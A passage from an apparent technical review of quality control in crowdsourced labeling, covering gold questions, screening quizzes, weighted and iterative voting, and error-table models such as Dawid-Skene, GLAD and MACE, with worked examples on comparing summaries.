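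Bragg and colleagues let a program decide at each step whether to give a rater a gold question, give them real work or replace them. The program assumes that raters are either skilled or unskilled, and that anyone may quit or start answering at random at any time. It gains 1 point for each right answer and loses a/(1 − a) points for each wrong one, where a is the accuracy the requester wants. At a target of 75%, it loses 3 points for a wrong answer, so a rater who is right exactly 75% of the time adds nothing to the score on average. In simulations, the program learned to test new raters with a block of gold questions, then insert about one for every six items, and add more whenever a rater missed one.

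They also replayed answers that people on Mechanical Turk had given when matching names in sentences to Wikipedia entries. The target accuracy was 85%, and they compared the program with a fixed test of seven gold questions at the start, which allowed at most one miss. A rater who is right 85% of the time fails that test 28% of the time. On the most favorable of three datasets, accuracy was 80% without testing, 87.5% with the fixed test and 91% with the program. On the other two, the program beat the fixed test by only about one point, largely because poor raters there often left early on their own. On one of these, it also collected fewer than half as many answers as the fixed test. Because the answers were recorded and replayed in random order, the experiment couldn't measure how raters react to being tested.

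### How many gold questions to mix into the work

Gold questions can also be used to correct raters' answers, which requires a different calculation. *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, 2013) examines how many gold questions to include when each rater answers a fixed number of items.

Their theory concerns numerical estimates, such as the price of a household item. Each answer is the true value plus the rater's personal bias plus a random error with variance σ². The requester estimates a rater's bias by averaging how far off they were on k gold items, and this estimate has a variance of σ²/k. Subtracting it from an ordinary answer leaves an error with variance σ² + σ²/k. If r raters answer each ordinary item and the requester averages their corrected answers, the expected squared error is

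(σ²/r)(1 + 1/k)

Giving each rater more gold questions reduces the factor 1 + 1/k, but it leaves fewer ordinary items per rater, which reduces r, the number of ratings each ordinary item receives. If m raters each answer ℓ items, k of them gold, and there are n ordinary items, then r = m(ℓ − k)/n. The error is therefore proportional to (1 + 1/k)/(ℓ − k). Setting the derivative to zero shows that the error is smallest when k² + 2k = ℓ, or k = √(ℓ + 1) − 1, which is close to √ℓ.

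For ℓ = 100, the rule of thumb gives 10 gold items and the exact answer is 9. Precision hardly matters near this point:

| Gold items out of 100 | Error above the minimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 9 | 0% |
| 20 | 7% |
| 30 | 21% |
| 50 | 67% |

CrowdFlower's old default of one gold question in five therefore loses little by this measure. If raters also differ in how noisy their answers are, the best number of gold questions rises to about 15.

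The requester needs fewer gold items if the method also learns from target items by comparing raters who answered the same ones. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler solved the case with as many raters as target items and random assignment. There, the 1/k in the formula shrinks to roughly ℓ/(nk), and the best number of gold items is about ℓ/√n. With ℓ = 100, that means 7 gold items for 200 target items and 1 for 10,000.

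At least one gold question is still necessary, because comparing raters with one another can't reveal a bias they all share. When 155 students estimated the prices of 80 household items, every one of them tended to guess too low. The theory's predictions of the best k were too low for this price data, but the error reduced accuracy only slightly. Its predictions matched a second dataset of American football forecasts. Using all the answers is also riskier than using gold alone if the model is wrong. In one simulation, the method that used all the answers assumed raters had no biases when they did. It needed nearly half of all items to be gold and still did worse than scoring raters on gold alone.

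These rules are only a guide for pairwise comparisons, because a choice between X and Y has no numerical bias to subtract and the theory assumes that every rater is kept. Ten gold questions may be ideal for correcting a rater who answers 100 items, but used as a screening test they let through 17% of guessers. The problem is worse in short jobs. For someone who answers 20 items, the rule gives about four gold questions. A pass mark of three out of four admits 31% of guessers, while requiring a perfect score excludes 59% of raters who are right 80% of the time. A company that wants to screen raters well should give each of them plenty of work, so that a long enough quiz takes up only a small share of it.

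Raters may also adapt to the test. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model a rater who chooses how hard to work and earns a bonus for passing. Such a rater might be right 90% of the time with effort and 80% without, and need 70% for the bonus. With 10 gold questions, not making an effort raises the risk of losing the bonus from 1% to 12%. With 100, the risk is below 1% even without effort, so the more precise test gives this rater less reason to work hard. In the model, the requester has to move the threshold closer to the quality it wants, and adding gold questions improves the test's reliability far more slowly than standard statistics would predict. The researchers recommend a few tens of gold questions, up to a hundred.

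To find that many, they suggest using a reward model, a program trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and picking the pairs with the most certain predictions. In most of the six datasets, when they took the tenth of pairs with the most certain predictions, more than 90% of those predictions matched the human label. If 10% of the answer keys are wrong, though, a rater who is right 80% of the time scores only 74% on average, and their chance of failing the 10-question quiz doubles to 25%. The researchers advise having experts check the selected pairs.

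Real raters seem less calculating than the model assumes. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 1,134 people on Mechanical Turk different quality thresholds for having their work accepted. The thresholds affected which raters stayed but didn't make them try harder. Raters who were above their threshold worked at their usual quality wherever the threshold was set, and those below it often quit.

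Hata and colleagues also found that a rater's average quality on their first five tasks predicted their quality at the end of the job to within 3.4 points on average, and they suggest using fewer gold questions once a rater has proved reliable. But each task in that study contained between 5 and 50 judgments, so five tasks are a much larger sample than five gold questions. The finding that quality stays stable is also based on raters who completed at least 100 tasks, which excludes anyone who cheated briefly and left, so occasional checks are still worthwhile.

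### Who pays for a wrongful rejection

To the requester, a false rejection is the loss of one rater among many, but the rater goes unpaid for the time spent on the quiz, since Appen does not pay those who fail its entry quiz. Suppose 100 competent raters take a 10-question quiz for the X and Y task, and each question takes two minutes because it involves reading an article and two summaries. With a pass mark of 7, 12 of them fail by bad luck and together lose four hours of pay.

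A rater's score also depends on which questions she happens to get. Suppose Dana gets 95% of easy gold pairs right and 60% of hard ones, and the platform draws her quiz at random. With seven easy pairs and three hard ones, she has a 3% chance of scoring below 7 out of 10. With three easy pairs and seven hard ones, the chance is 33%. She could read every article carefully and still score lower than a lucky guesser. The company can remove much of this luck by giving every rater the same mix of easy and hard questions.

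*Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* objects to screening questions because people who fail them have done unpaid work. It also objects to requiring a long record of accepted tasks, which people may have to build up through poorly paid work. Requesters can instead pay a broad group for an initial task and invite back only those who did well. They can also collect everyone's answers and then drop the weakest raters, or buy more judgments per item.

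Paying people to take the test is affordable. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) paid $2 for a reading test that took 8 to 10 minutes, plus $1 for passing. Of the 400 people who took it, 249 passed and 194 went on to the main task. The test therefore cost about $1,050 before fees, or $5.40 for each rater in the main task. But only people with at least 5,000 completed tasks could apply, so the study still relied on the kind of record that the 2021 paper criticizes.

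Long tests drive away good raters too, even when the tests are paid. In *Needle in a Haystack* (2022), a search for reliable summarization raters on Mechanical Turk, 26 people passed a qualification task, but only 12 completed the ten further batches that tested their endurance.

Raters who fail a check can be retrained instead of removed. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?*, the researchers paused any rater who fell below the required level, retrained them on the kinds of comment they had found ambiguous, and let them qualify again. They then reviewed the affected batches and relabeled comments where necessary. This was feasible with only 14 raters, but would be much harder with an anonymous crowd of hundreds.

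## Weighting each vote by the rater's measured accuracy

Raters who pass a gold-question test still differ in skill, but a majority vote counts them all equally. A weighted vote adds up the trust weights of the raters who chose each answer and picks the answer with the largest total. Majority vote is the special case in which every weight is 1.

### Appen's confidence score

On Appen's platform the weight is the rater's trust score, which comes from her performance on gold questions. Appen's *How to Calculate a Confidence Score* gives the rule: add the trust scores behind each answer, divide by the sum of all the trust scores, and choose the answer with the highest share. In the published example, eight raters choose among three answers:

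| Answer | Sum of trust scores | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Beef | 4.4703 | 4.4703 / 7.2505 = 0.6166 |
| Chicken | 1.8571 | 0.2561 |
| Veggie | 0.9231 | 0.1273 |
| All | 7.2505 | 1 |

Since no trust score exceeds 1, the eight raters must have split five, two and one. Beef's share of an unweighted vote would have been 5/8 = 0.625, so weighting changed that share by less than a percentage point.

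The name "confidence" suggests the chance that the answer is right, but the score measures only how far the raters agree. Dividing by the total cancels out how good they are as a group. If every trust score fell by half, the confidence would stay the same. Suppose that several equally accurate raters judge a pair of summaries, and that their mistakes are independent:

| Accuracy of each rater | Votes | Confidence | Chance the winner is right |
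|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 to 0 | 1.00 | 77% |
| 0.6 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 77% |
| 0.9 | 3 to 0 | 1.00 | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 99.9% |

*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) compared the stated confidence of several voting methods with how often they were right, using 39 sets of human judgments. Majority vote was underconfident, while methods that model each rater's errors were overconfident. The proposed fix is to blend a method's output with that of other methods, then rescale the result to make the probabilities more or less extreme. A requester with enough gold questions can do a simpler check of whether the winning answer is correct about 80% of the time on gold items with confidence near 0.8.

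### The best weight for independent raters

To find the weight that makes the fewest mistakes, suppose that X and Y are equally likely to have written the better summary, and that rater i picks the better one with probability pᵢ. If X is better, a vote for X has probability pᵢ. If Y is better, it has probability 1 − pᵢ. By Bayes' rule, a vote for X therefore multiplies the odds in X's favor by pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), and a vote for Y divides them by the same amount. If the raters' mistakes are independent, these factors multiply together, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

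ln(odds for X) = Σ ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) over votes for X − Σ ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) over votes for Y

Each rater's weight is the log-odds of her being right, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is her accuracy. X wins if the total weight of the votes for it exceeds the total weight of the votes for Y. A rater who guesses has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so her vote for X counts as evidence for Y.

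Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that no other rule does better under these assumptions, as Berend and Kontorovich (2013) recount in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*. This is because the rule picks the more probable answer for any pattern of votes, so changing its choice could only raise the chance of a mistake.

Now suppose that a rater with an accuracy of 0.9 chooses X and two raters with an accuracy of 0.6 choose Y:

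| Weight | Total for X | Total for Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (majority vote) | 1 | 2 | Y |
| p (Appen) | 0.9 | 1.2 | Y |
| ln(p/(1 − p)) | 2.20 | 0.81 | X |

The odds for X are 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. Y would win under Appen's rule with a confidence of 1.2/2.1 = 0.57, although it has only a 20% chance of being right. Over many pairs, these three raters would be right 79% of the time by majority vote or by Appen's rule. With log-odds weights, the best rater's vote always decides the result, which is right 90% of the time.

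Appen's weights go wrong here because they count weak raters' votes too heavily. Someone guessing between two options has a trust score of about 0.5, more than half that of the best rater in the example. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) tested the same rule alongside a variant called soft voting, which gives the rater's accuracy, p, to the answer they chose and 1 − p to the other. In the example, X would get 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.7 and Y would get 1.3, so X would win. With two options, soft voting is equivalent to giving each rater a weight of 2p − 1, which is zero for a guesser.

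The log-odds rule is reliable only if raters make their errors independently. If two raters with an accuracy of 0.9 agree, the formula gives odds of 81 to 1. But if the second rater always makes the same mistakes as the first, her vote adds no information and the odds are still 9 to 1. Shared errors would make a method overconfident in the same way as in the 39 datasets.

### Estimating accuracy from a few questions

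The requester has to estimate p from gold questions. If a rater gets five out of five right, her estimated accuracy is 1 and her weight is ln(1/0), which is infinite, so she outvotes any number of raters with finite weights. Yet a rater whose true accuracy is 80% gets five out of five a third of the time, and one whose true accuracy is 60% does so 8% of the time. If two raters with perfect scores disagree, the formula gives no answer.

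Smoothing repairs this by adding a few imaginary answers to each rater's record. For a rater with k right answers out of g, the weight becomes

ln((k + α)/(g − k + β))

where α and β are the numbers of imaginary right and wrong answers. With one of each, five out of five gives ln(6/1) = 1.79, and fifty out of fifty gives ln(51/1) = 3.93, so a long perfect record counts for more than a short one. Berend and Kontorovich show that this is more than a convenient fix. If the raters' accuracies follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, then the smoothed weight with that distribution's α and β is the best one possible.

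Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer means assuming that every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which is too pessimistic for a crowd in which most people are competent. A company whose past raters averaged 80% could use α = 8 and β = 2 instead. A new rater who gets three out of five right would then have a weight of 1.01 rather than 0.29, because a short run of bad luck would count for less.

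Berend and Kontorovich also compared the rules in simulations with five raters. When they chose accuracies that made simple linear weights perform as badly as possible, the smoothed rule was best with very few test questions, and unsmoothed log-odds weights became best at about 13. When they drew the accuracies evenly from the whole range, the smoothed rule was always best, and the unsmoothed rule needed about 60 questions to beat the linear one. Half of the raters in that second crowd were worse than guessing, so it was little like a screened crowd, but few requesters ask anyone 60 gold questions. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that if the requester knows every accuracy exactly, linear weights of p − ½ never do more than 1/16, or about 6 percentage points, worse than the best rule.

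In experiments with real raters, Li and Liu (2015), in *Cheaper and Better*, estimated each rater's accuracy from ten gold questions. They found that linear weights sometimes beat log-odds weights, because log-odds weights let a few raters with near-perfect scores dominate the vote. Log-odds weights improved with more gold questions or a tighter cap on the estimated accuracies.

Using scores from the entry quiz creates a further problem, because selection inflates the average score of those who pass. On a ten-question quiz with a pass mark of 7, guessers who pass average 74%, while raters who are right 80% of the time and pass average 83%. The two groups therefore look much closer in accuracy than they are, and unsmoothed log-odds weights based on those averages would give a guesser's vote about two thirds the weight of a competent rater's. Gold questions answered after the quiz give a fairer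 estimate.

### What weighting gained in practice

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, made an early test of log-odds weights on Mechanical Turk. They collected ten judgments per item on tasks for which experts had already supplied answers. Averaged over groups of two to ten raters, weighting raised accuracy over majority vote by 4.0 points when raters judged whether one sentence followed from another, and by 3.4 points when they judged which of two events in a text happened first. On a third task, choosing the right sense of the word "president", there was no room for improvement because majority vote was already almost perfect.

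A company with ten gold questions per rater should probably expect smaller gains than these. The researchers tested the weights on one twentieth of the items at a time and estimated them from the rest, so nearly every item a rater answered served as a gold question. The average also includes even-sized groups, where majority vote breaks ties at random.

Their weights also depended on which label a rater gave, not only on her overall accuracy. Suppose a rater who checks summaries for errors calls 90% of the accurate ones accurate, but also 40% of the inaccurate ones. Her "accurate" votes are weak evidence, with a weight of ln(0.9/0.4) = 0.81, while her "inaccurate" votes have a weight of ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79. This method suits lenient or harsh raters, but the requester needs enough gold questions of both kinds to estimate two error rates per person.

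### Li and Yu's error bounds and iterative vote

How the error of a vote depends on the weights and the size of the crowd is the subject of Li and Yu (2014), *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*. For a two-option question that every rater answers, with a weight νᵢ for rater i, they prove that

average error ≤ exp(−t²/2), where t = Σ νᵢ(2pᵢ − 1) / √(Σ νᵢ²)

as long as t is not negative. For a majority vote of M raters with an average accuracy of p̄, this becomes exp(−2M(p̄ − ½)²). The error therefore shrinks exponentially as the crowd grows, provided that the average rater beats guessing. If the average rater is worse than guessing, a larger crowd makes the majority more certain to be wrong.

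The bound is far too loose for small groups. With five raters who are right 70% of the time, it guarantees only that the error is below 67%, but the true error is 16%. With 100 such raters, it guarantees an error below 0.04%.

It is more useful for choosing weights. The value of t is largest when each weight is proportional to 2p − 1, the same weight that soft voting implies. For a question with L options, this weight becomes Lp − 1, and the log-odds weight becomes ln((L − 1)p/(1 − p)). Li and Yu point out that the first is a linear approximation to the second, accurate near the level of guessing. With two options, doubling 2p − 1 to put it on the same scale gives a rater with accuracy 0.6 a weight of 0.40, compared with a log-odds weight of 0.41. At 0.9, the weights are 1.60 and 2.20, so the linear rule gives less weight to raters who seem excellent.

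Li and Yu based their iterative weighted vote on this result. Their method needs no gold questions. The program takes a majority vote on every item and scores each rater by how often she agreed with the majority answers. On a two-option task, someone who agreed 85% of the time gets a weight of 0.7, and someone who agreed 55% of the time gets 0.1. The program then repeats the vote with these weights and rescores the raters, continuing until the results stop changing.

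In one test, 17 people on Mechanical Turk sorted 159 photographs of faces by type of smile, with an average accuracy of only 65%. Given plenty of judgments, the iterative vote had an error rate about 2 percentage points lower than the best competing method and ran over 100 times faster. On web search results that raters had scored from 1 to 5 for relevance, it generally beat majority vote by at least 4 points.

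Reweighting depends on the first majority vote being mostly right. Li and Yu could prove a guarantee only for a single round of reweighting, on two-option questions that every rater answers. The guarantee requires raters to have an average accuracy of about 57% in a crowd of 100, but 94% in a group of five.

### When weighting adds little

Weights can change a result only when raters differ enough for a skilled minority to outvote the rest. Screening removes much of that difference. If all the raters on the X and Y task have trust scores between 0.7 and 1, Appen's rule will always pick the same winner as a plain vote among five raters, because three raters total at least 2.1 and the other two total at most 2.0.

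Log-odds weights differ more, so one rater with an accuracy of 0.95 outvotes three at 0.7. But they too leave the result unchanged when the raters are similarly accurate. For five raters with accuracies of 0.75, 0.80, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.85, the two most accurate have a combined weight of 3.47 and the other three 3.87, so the majority always wins.

Simulations show the same contrast. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), learned log-odds weights raised accuracy from 60% to 73% in one group of independent judges of uneven quality, whereas groups of uniformly strong judges had little room to improve. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) trained a program to sort products using simulated votes. With three or five votes per item, weighting the votes by reliability made the program no better than majority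 vote did, and with seven it made the program only 0.6 points better.

If most of the difference in accuracy is between competent raters and very poor ones, dropping the weakest may be enough. For two-option questions, Li and Liu score a group by adding up (2p − 1)² for each rater, where p is the rater's accuracy, and dividing by the square root of the group's size. A rater with accuracy 0.9 scores 0.64 alone. Adding a rater with accuracy 0.6 lowers the score to 0.68/√2 = 0.48, so their method leaves the second rater out. It also penalizes raters whose accuracy is uncertain. On three real datasets with 31 to 39 raters each, the groups it selected had fewer than ten raters and did about as well as much larger groups, or better.

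Weighting can also make results worse if accuracy on gold questions poorly predicts accuracy on the real items. *SemStyle* (2018), a study of computer-written image captions, shows how this mismatch can arise. It used clear examples as gold questions, removed those that raters often got wrong, and added items on which all three raters had agreed. Each step was sensible, but together they probably made the gold questions easier than the other items. The study gave equal weight to every rater who scored at least 70% on the gold questions.

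That was a reasonable choice, because easy gold questions hide differences between raters. Two raters might both score 95% on them, while one is right on 80% of close pairs and the other on 60%. They would get equal weights of 2.94 when they should get 1.39 and 0.41. Inflated weights also make the combined vote look too certain. Three agreeing raters with scores of 95% imply odds of nearly 7,000 to 1, but if their accuracy on close pairs is 65%, the true odds are about 6 to 1.

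A single score can also hide differences in what raters are good at. Li and Yu simulated one group that was right on 90% of one set of items and 60% of another, and a second group that was right on 50% and 70%. If the sets are the same size, the first group averages 75% and the second 60%, so the first group gets more weight even on the items where the second is better. They saw a similar pattern in the smile data. The company might therefore need separate weights for football reports and court rulings, with enough gold questions for each.

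Finally, the derivation assumes that one summary is better. Where X and Y differ only in style, p has no meaning, and a large weight lets one careful reader's taste override three other people's. Even a plain majority vote exaggerates the preference. If 60% of people prefer X's style on every pair, X will win the majority vote among five raters on 68% of pairs. In such cases, the company should report the share of individual judgments, not the share of pairs won.

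### Collecting judgments until confidence is high enough

Collecting five judgments for every pair is wasteful when the first few raters agree. Appen's Dynamic Judgments feature collects a minimum number of judgments, then stops once the raters agree enough or the maximum is reached. The requester can define enough agreement as a certain number of matching answers or a minimum confidence. Appen recommends starting with two judgments and setting the maximum between three and five.

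With equal trust scores and a required confidence of 0.70, two matching votes give a confidence of 1.00 and collection stops. If the first two raters disagree, the confidence is 0.50, and a third vote raises it to 0.67, still too low. A fourth vote that agrees with the third raises it to 0.75 and stops collection. If the fourth vote goes the other way, the confidence returns to 0.50 and the fifth vote decides.

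Trust scores affect whether an item needs another vote. In Appen's example, the required confidence is 0.65, and three raters have trust scores of 100, 100 and 66.67. If the two raters with scores of 100 agree and the third disagrees, the confidence is 200/266.67 = 0.75 and the item is finished. If one of them agrees with the third rater instead, the confidence is 166.67/266.67 = 0.63, and the platform asks a fourth person. Appen advises against using the confidence criterion in jobs without gold questions, because those jobs have no trust scores to weight the votes.

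The savings can be large. Suppose every rater is right 70% of the time, and the company uses the 0.70 requirement with two to five votes. It would need an average of 3.0 votes per pair and get 82% of pairs right, compared with 78% for three votes on every pair and 84% for five. For 200 pairs, the company would buy about 600 judgments instead of the 1,000 needed for five votes on every pair, and lose 2 percentage points of accuracy.

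The threshold is still not the probability that a result is right. With these raters, a pair that stops at two to zero has a confidence of 1.00 and one that stops at three to one has 0.75. Both results are right 84% of the time, because both have a lead of two and only the lead matters under the log-odds rule. A company that wants to be 95% sure of each pair needs to keep collecting votes until one side's log-odds total leads by ln(19) = 2.94. With raters who are 70% accurate, that takes a lead of four votes, which requires about nine votes per pair on average.

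A high confidence threshold can also be expensive when raters are divided. Desthuilliers (2025), in Appen's *Dynamic Judgments*, describes a threshold of 0.8 that some items reach after three judgments and others only after seven, and presents this as a trade-off between cost and consistent reliability. But if 60% of raters prefer X on some pair, its confidence will settle near 0.6, below the threshold, however many people vote. The maximum number of judgments keeps such pairs from using up the budget.

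When the company adds up the results, it should weight every pair equally. Disputed pairs collect up to five judgments and easy ones only two, so counting every vote equally would give the most disputed pairs the most influence.

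## Estimating trust from agreement between raters

A requester without gold questions can still assess raters by comparing their judgments. If several people judge the same pairs, someone who often disagrees with the rest is probably less accurate. Li and Yu's iterative vote used this idea to give each rater a single weight, and other methods get more detail from the same votes.

### Agreement with the aggregate

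The simplest measure is the share of items on which a rater's answer matches the combined answer. Appen calls it "Wawa", for worker agreement with aggregate, and offers it for jobs without gold questions. Appen's *Calculating Worker Agreement with Aggregate (Wawa)* gives the example of a rater who answers A, C, B, C, B, D to six items, where the combined answers are A, C, B, B, D, D. She matches four of the six, so her score is 67%.

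This score overstates the reliability of poor raters, because each rater's own vote is part of the aggregate. Suppose one of five raters guesses and the other four are each right 70% of the time. The four split evenly on 26% of pairs, where the guesser's vote decides the result and so always matches it. She matches half of the rest by chance, for a total of 63%. A fifth rater who was also right 70% of the time would score only 75%. If the company instead compares each rater with the majority of the other four and skips the ties, the guesser scores 50% and the competent rater 65%.

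*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* tested a vote that weights each rater by their agreement with the aggregate. On its datasets with many judgments per item, the gap between the vote's confidence and its accuracy averaged 10.3 percentage points, compared with 12.3 for a plain majority vote. On its large-scale datasets, the gaps were nearly equal, at 11.6 and 12.0.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) argues that high agreement on the standard measures is neither necessary nor sufficient for high-quality labels. Careful raters can disagree about hard items, and careless raters will often agree if they all favor the same answer. The paper recommends modeling how each rater makes mistakes.

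### The Dawid-Skene method

The classic model of this kind comes from medicine, where several people may record the same fact about a patient when nobody knows the true answer. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates from these records. Their method estimates a table for each rater that gives the chance of each possible answer for each true answer.

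Ipeirotis, in *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, reduces the method to four steps:

1. Guess the correct answer to every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as correct and estimate each rater's error table.
3. Use the error tables to work out the answers again.
4. Go back to step 2, and repeat until the results stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule, as the log-odds weights do, but with a separate error rate for each true answer. If πₜ is the share of items whose true answer is t, and Cⱼ(t, k) is the chance that rater j answers k when the truth is t, then

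P(truth is t, given the votes) ∝ πₜ × Cⱼ(t, j's vote), multiplied over all raters j

This gives a probability for each answer, so from the second round on, step 2 counts fractions. A pair with a 60% chance that the second text is better adds 0.6 to one row of each rater's table and 0.4 to the other. No round makes the observed votes less probable under the model. The process can still settle on a solution that is not the best overall, so the starting guess matters.

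### One round on twenty pairs

Suppose five raters compare 20 pairs of summaries from X and Y. The company shuffles the order of each pair, so the better summary is equally likely to come first or second. Eve and Finn always choose the first one. Dana, Ali and Ben read the texts but don't always agree:

| Pairs | Dana, Ali and Ben | Eve and Finn | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | All choose first | First | First, 5 to 0 |
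| 3 | Two choose first, one second | First | First, 4 to 1 |
| 3 | One chooses first, two second | First | First, 3 to 2 |
| 7 | All choose second | First | Second, 3 to 2 |

Dana, Ali and Ben are each the odd one out once in the second row and once in the third.

**Step 1.** The majority vote picks the first summary in 13 pairs and the second in 7. Dana agrees with it on 17 of the 20 pairs, or 85%. Eve, who doesn't read the summaries, agrees with it on 13, or 65%.

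**Step 2.** The company counts each rater's votes against these results. Ali's and Ben's counts are the same as Dana's, and Finn's are the same as Eve's:

| | Dana chose first | Dana chose second | Eve chose first | Eve chose second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority chose first (13 pairs) | 10 | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| Majority chose second (7 pairs) | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Smoothing the counts by adding one imaginary vote to each cell gives Dana an 11/15 chance of choosing the first summary when it is better and an 8/9 chance of choosing the second when it is better. Eve has a 14/15 chance of choosing the first summary when it is better and an 8/9 chance of choosing it when it is worse.

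**Step 3.** Take a pair from the third row, where Dana chose the first summary and Ali and Ben chose the second. The chance of these five votes is

- 11/15 × (4/15)² × (14/15)² ≈ 0.045 if the first summary is better
- 1/9 × (8/9)² × (8/9)² ≈ 0.069 if the second is better

The second summary therefore has a 0.069/(0.069 + 0.045) = 60% chance of being better, which reverses the majority vote. Eve's and Finn's votes hardly matter because they are almost equally likely whichever summary is better.

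**Step 4.** A second round raises the probability to 74%, and further rounds bring it to about 81%. The final estimates favor the first summary in ten pairs and the second in ten, as the three readers did.

### What an error table catches

Ipeirotis found an extreme version of Eve while paying people on Mechanical Turk to rate websites for advertisers. The categories were G (general audience), PG (parental guidance), R (restricted) and X (pornography). A comparison with nine other raters showed that one suspicious rater had labeled 99.9% of the G sites and 99.2% of the X sites as G.

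If 85% of the sites are G and 15% are X, a rater who always answers G is wrong only 15% of the time, while an honest rater who gets 80% of each kind right is wrong 20% of the time. A requester who goes by raw accuracy would therefore keep the spammer and might dismiss the honest rater. The error table shows that the spammer gives the same answer whatever the site contains, so those answers carry no information about the site.

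A rater with a high error rate can also be useful. The chief executive of the company that needed the ratings was much stricter than everyone else, labeling 80% of G sites as PG and every PG site as R. If 85% of sites are G and 5% belong to each other category, that is an error rate of 73%. But the errors were predictable. Any site the executive labeled PG was actually G, so the requester could correct the label.

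Ipeirotis scores raters by how much uncertainty remains after this correction. If the true categories have probabilities p₁, p₂, … given a rater's answer, the expected error is 1 − Σp². When a good rater answers G, the true category might be G with 99% probability and PG with 1%, which gives an expected error of 1 − 0.99² − 0.01² = 0.0198. When all four categories are equally common, the spammer's G leaves each at 25%, for an expected error of 0.75. The quality score is 1 minus the rater's expected error divided by the spammer's. The good rater therefore scores 1 − 0.0198/0.75 = 0.97, and the spammer scores zero.

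The same reasoning applies to raters who favor the first text only some of the time. Suppose a rater picks the first summary in 95% of the pairs where it is better and in 45% of the pairs where it is worse. Her overall accuracy is 75%. When she chooses the first summary, the odds that it is better are 0.95/0.45, or about 2 to 1. When she chooses the second, the odds that it is better are 0.55/0.05, or 11 to 1. With a single accuracy score, both votes would get odds of 3 to 1.

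To see this, the company has to build the tables from the position of the chosen text. If it records only whether she chose X or Y, and the order is random, her habit looks like ordinary noise and both kinds of vote get the same weight.

### Difficult items and random answers

Dawid and Skene's model treats all items with the same true answer as equally hard. A rater who happens to get many close pairs will therefore look worse than one who gets easy pairs. GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, gives every item its own difficulty. The chance that a rater is right is

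P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the rater's ability and β is how easy the item is. On an easy pair with β = 1, a rater with α = 2 is right 88% of the time and one with α = 0.5 is right 62% of the time. On a hard pair with β = 0.2, they are right 60% and 52% of the time. A mistake on a hard pair therefore barely lowers the estimate of a rater's ability. But GLAD has only one number per rater, so it can't represent a habit such as favoring the first text, and it might give the rater who marked everything G a high ability.

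MACE, from Hovy and colleagues in 2013, assumes that on each item a rater either gives the correct answer or "spams", which means answering at random according to the rater's own habits, without regard to the item. A rater who reads 60% of the pairs and clicks on the first text for the rest would always be right when the first text is better and right 60% of the time when the second is. MACE would estimate both the 60% and the habit of clicking on the first text. Its weakness is that it assumes raters who aren't spamming are always right, when even careful raters make mistakes on close pairs.

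### How the methods compare

*SQUARE* (Sheshadri and Lease, 2013) compared several methods on real crowd votes with known correct answers. Averaged over seven datasets with two options per item, and without using any gold answers, majority vote was right 79.2% of the time, Dawid-Skene 82.2% and GLAD 78.7%. The more complex methods gained little or nothing over majority vote where raters were already accurate, as when they judged which of two events came first. GLAD did best on the photographs of smiles that Li and Yu also used. Each method beat every other in at least one condition.

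The researchers also replaced the real votes with simulated ones to control how accurate the raters were. When the raters averaged 65% accuracy, Dawid-Skene got 85% of the items right and majority vote got 67%. When they averaged 95%, both methods were nearly perfect. The advantage at 65% is probably larger than a requester would see, because the simulated raters made their errors independently, as Dawid-Skene assumes.

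Error tables also need plenty of data. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, had five LLM judges score news summaries on a scale from 1 to 5 and measured how closely the combined scores followed the experts' ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Method | All 1,600 summaries | Random sets of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.555 | 0.529 |
| GLAD | 0.545 | 0.543 |
| MACE | 0.533 | 0.546 |
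| AGORA | 0.556 | 0.550 |

On a five-point scale, each judge's error table has 25 cells. With 50 summaries, 86% of the cells had fewer than five observations, and Dawid-Skene lost nearly all of its advantage over the plain average. Ahn's own method, AGORA, uses only five numbers per judge, one for how closely the scores follow quality and four for where the judge separates adjacent scores. A choice between two texts needs only a two-by-two table, so the company would be less likely to run short of data.

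Ahn suggests a way to tell in advance whether weighting is worthwhile. The requester measures how well each judge agrees with the others on average, then divides the standard deviation of these figures by their mean. In 60 random panels, AGORA tended to gain more over the plain average when this ratio was larger. With all 14 judges, whose agreement was more even, it gained almost nothing (0.577 against 0.572). The judges were all language models, but the calculation would work the same way for people.

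### GENIE: finding bad raters who share no items

Khashabi and colleagues' evaluation system, GENIE, collects only one rating for each translation, summary or other generated text, so they couldn't compare raters with one another. They tried clustering the raters without gold questions, but this performed poorly. They then applied a probabilistic model to raters' answers to gold questions instead of to agreement between raters.

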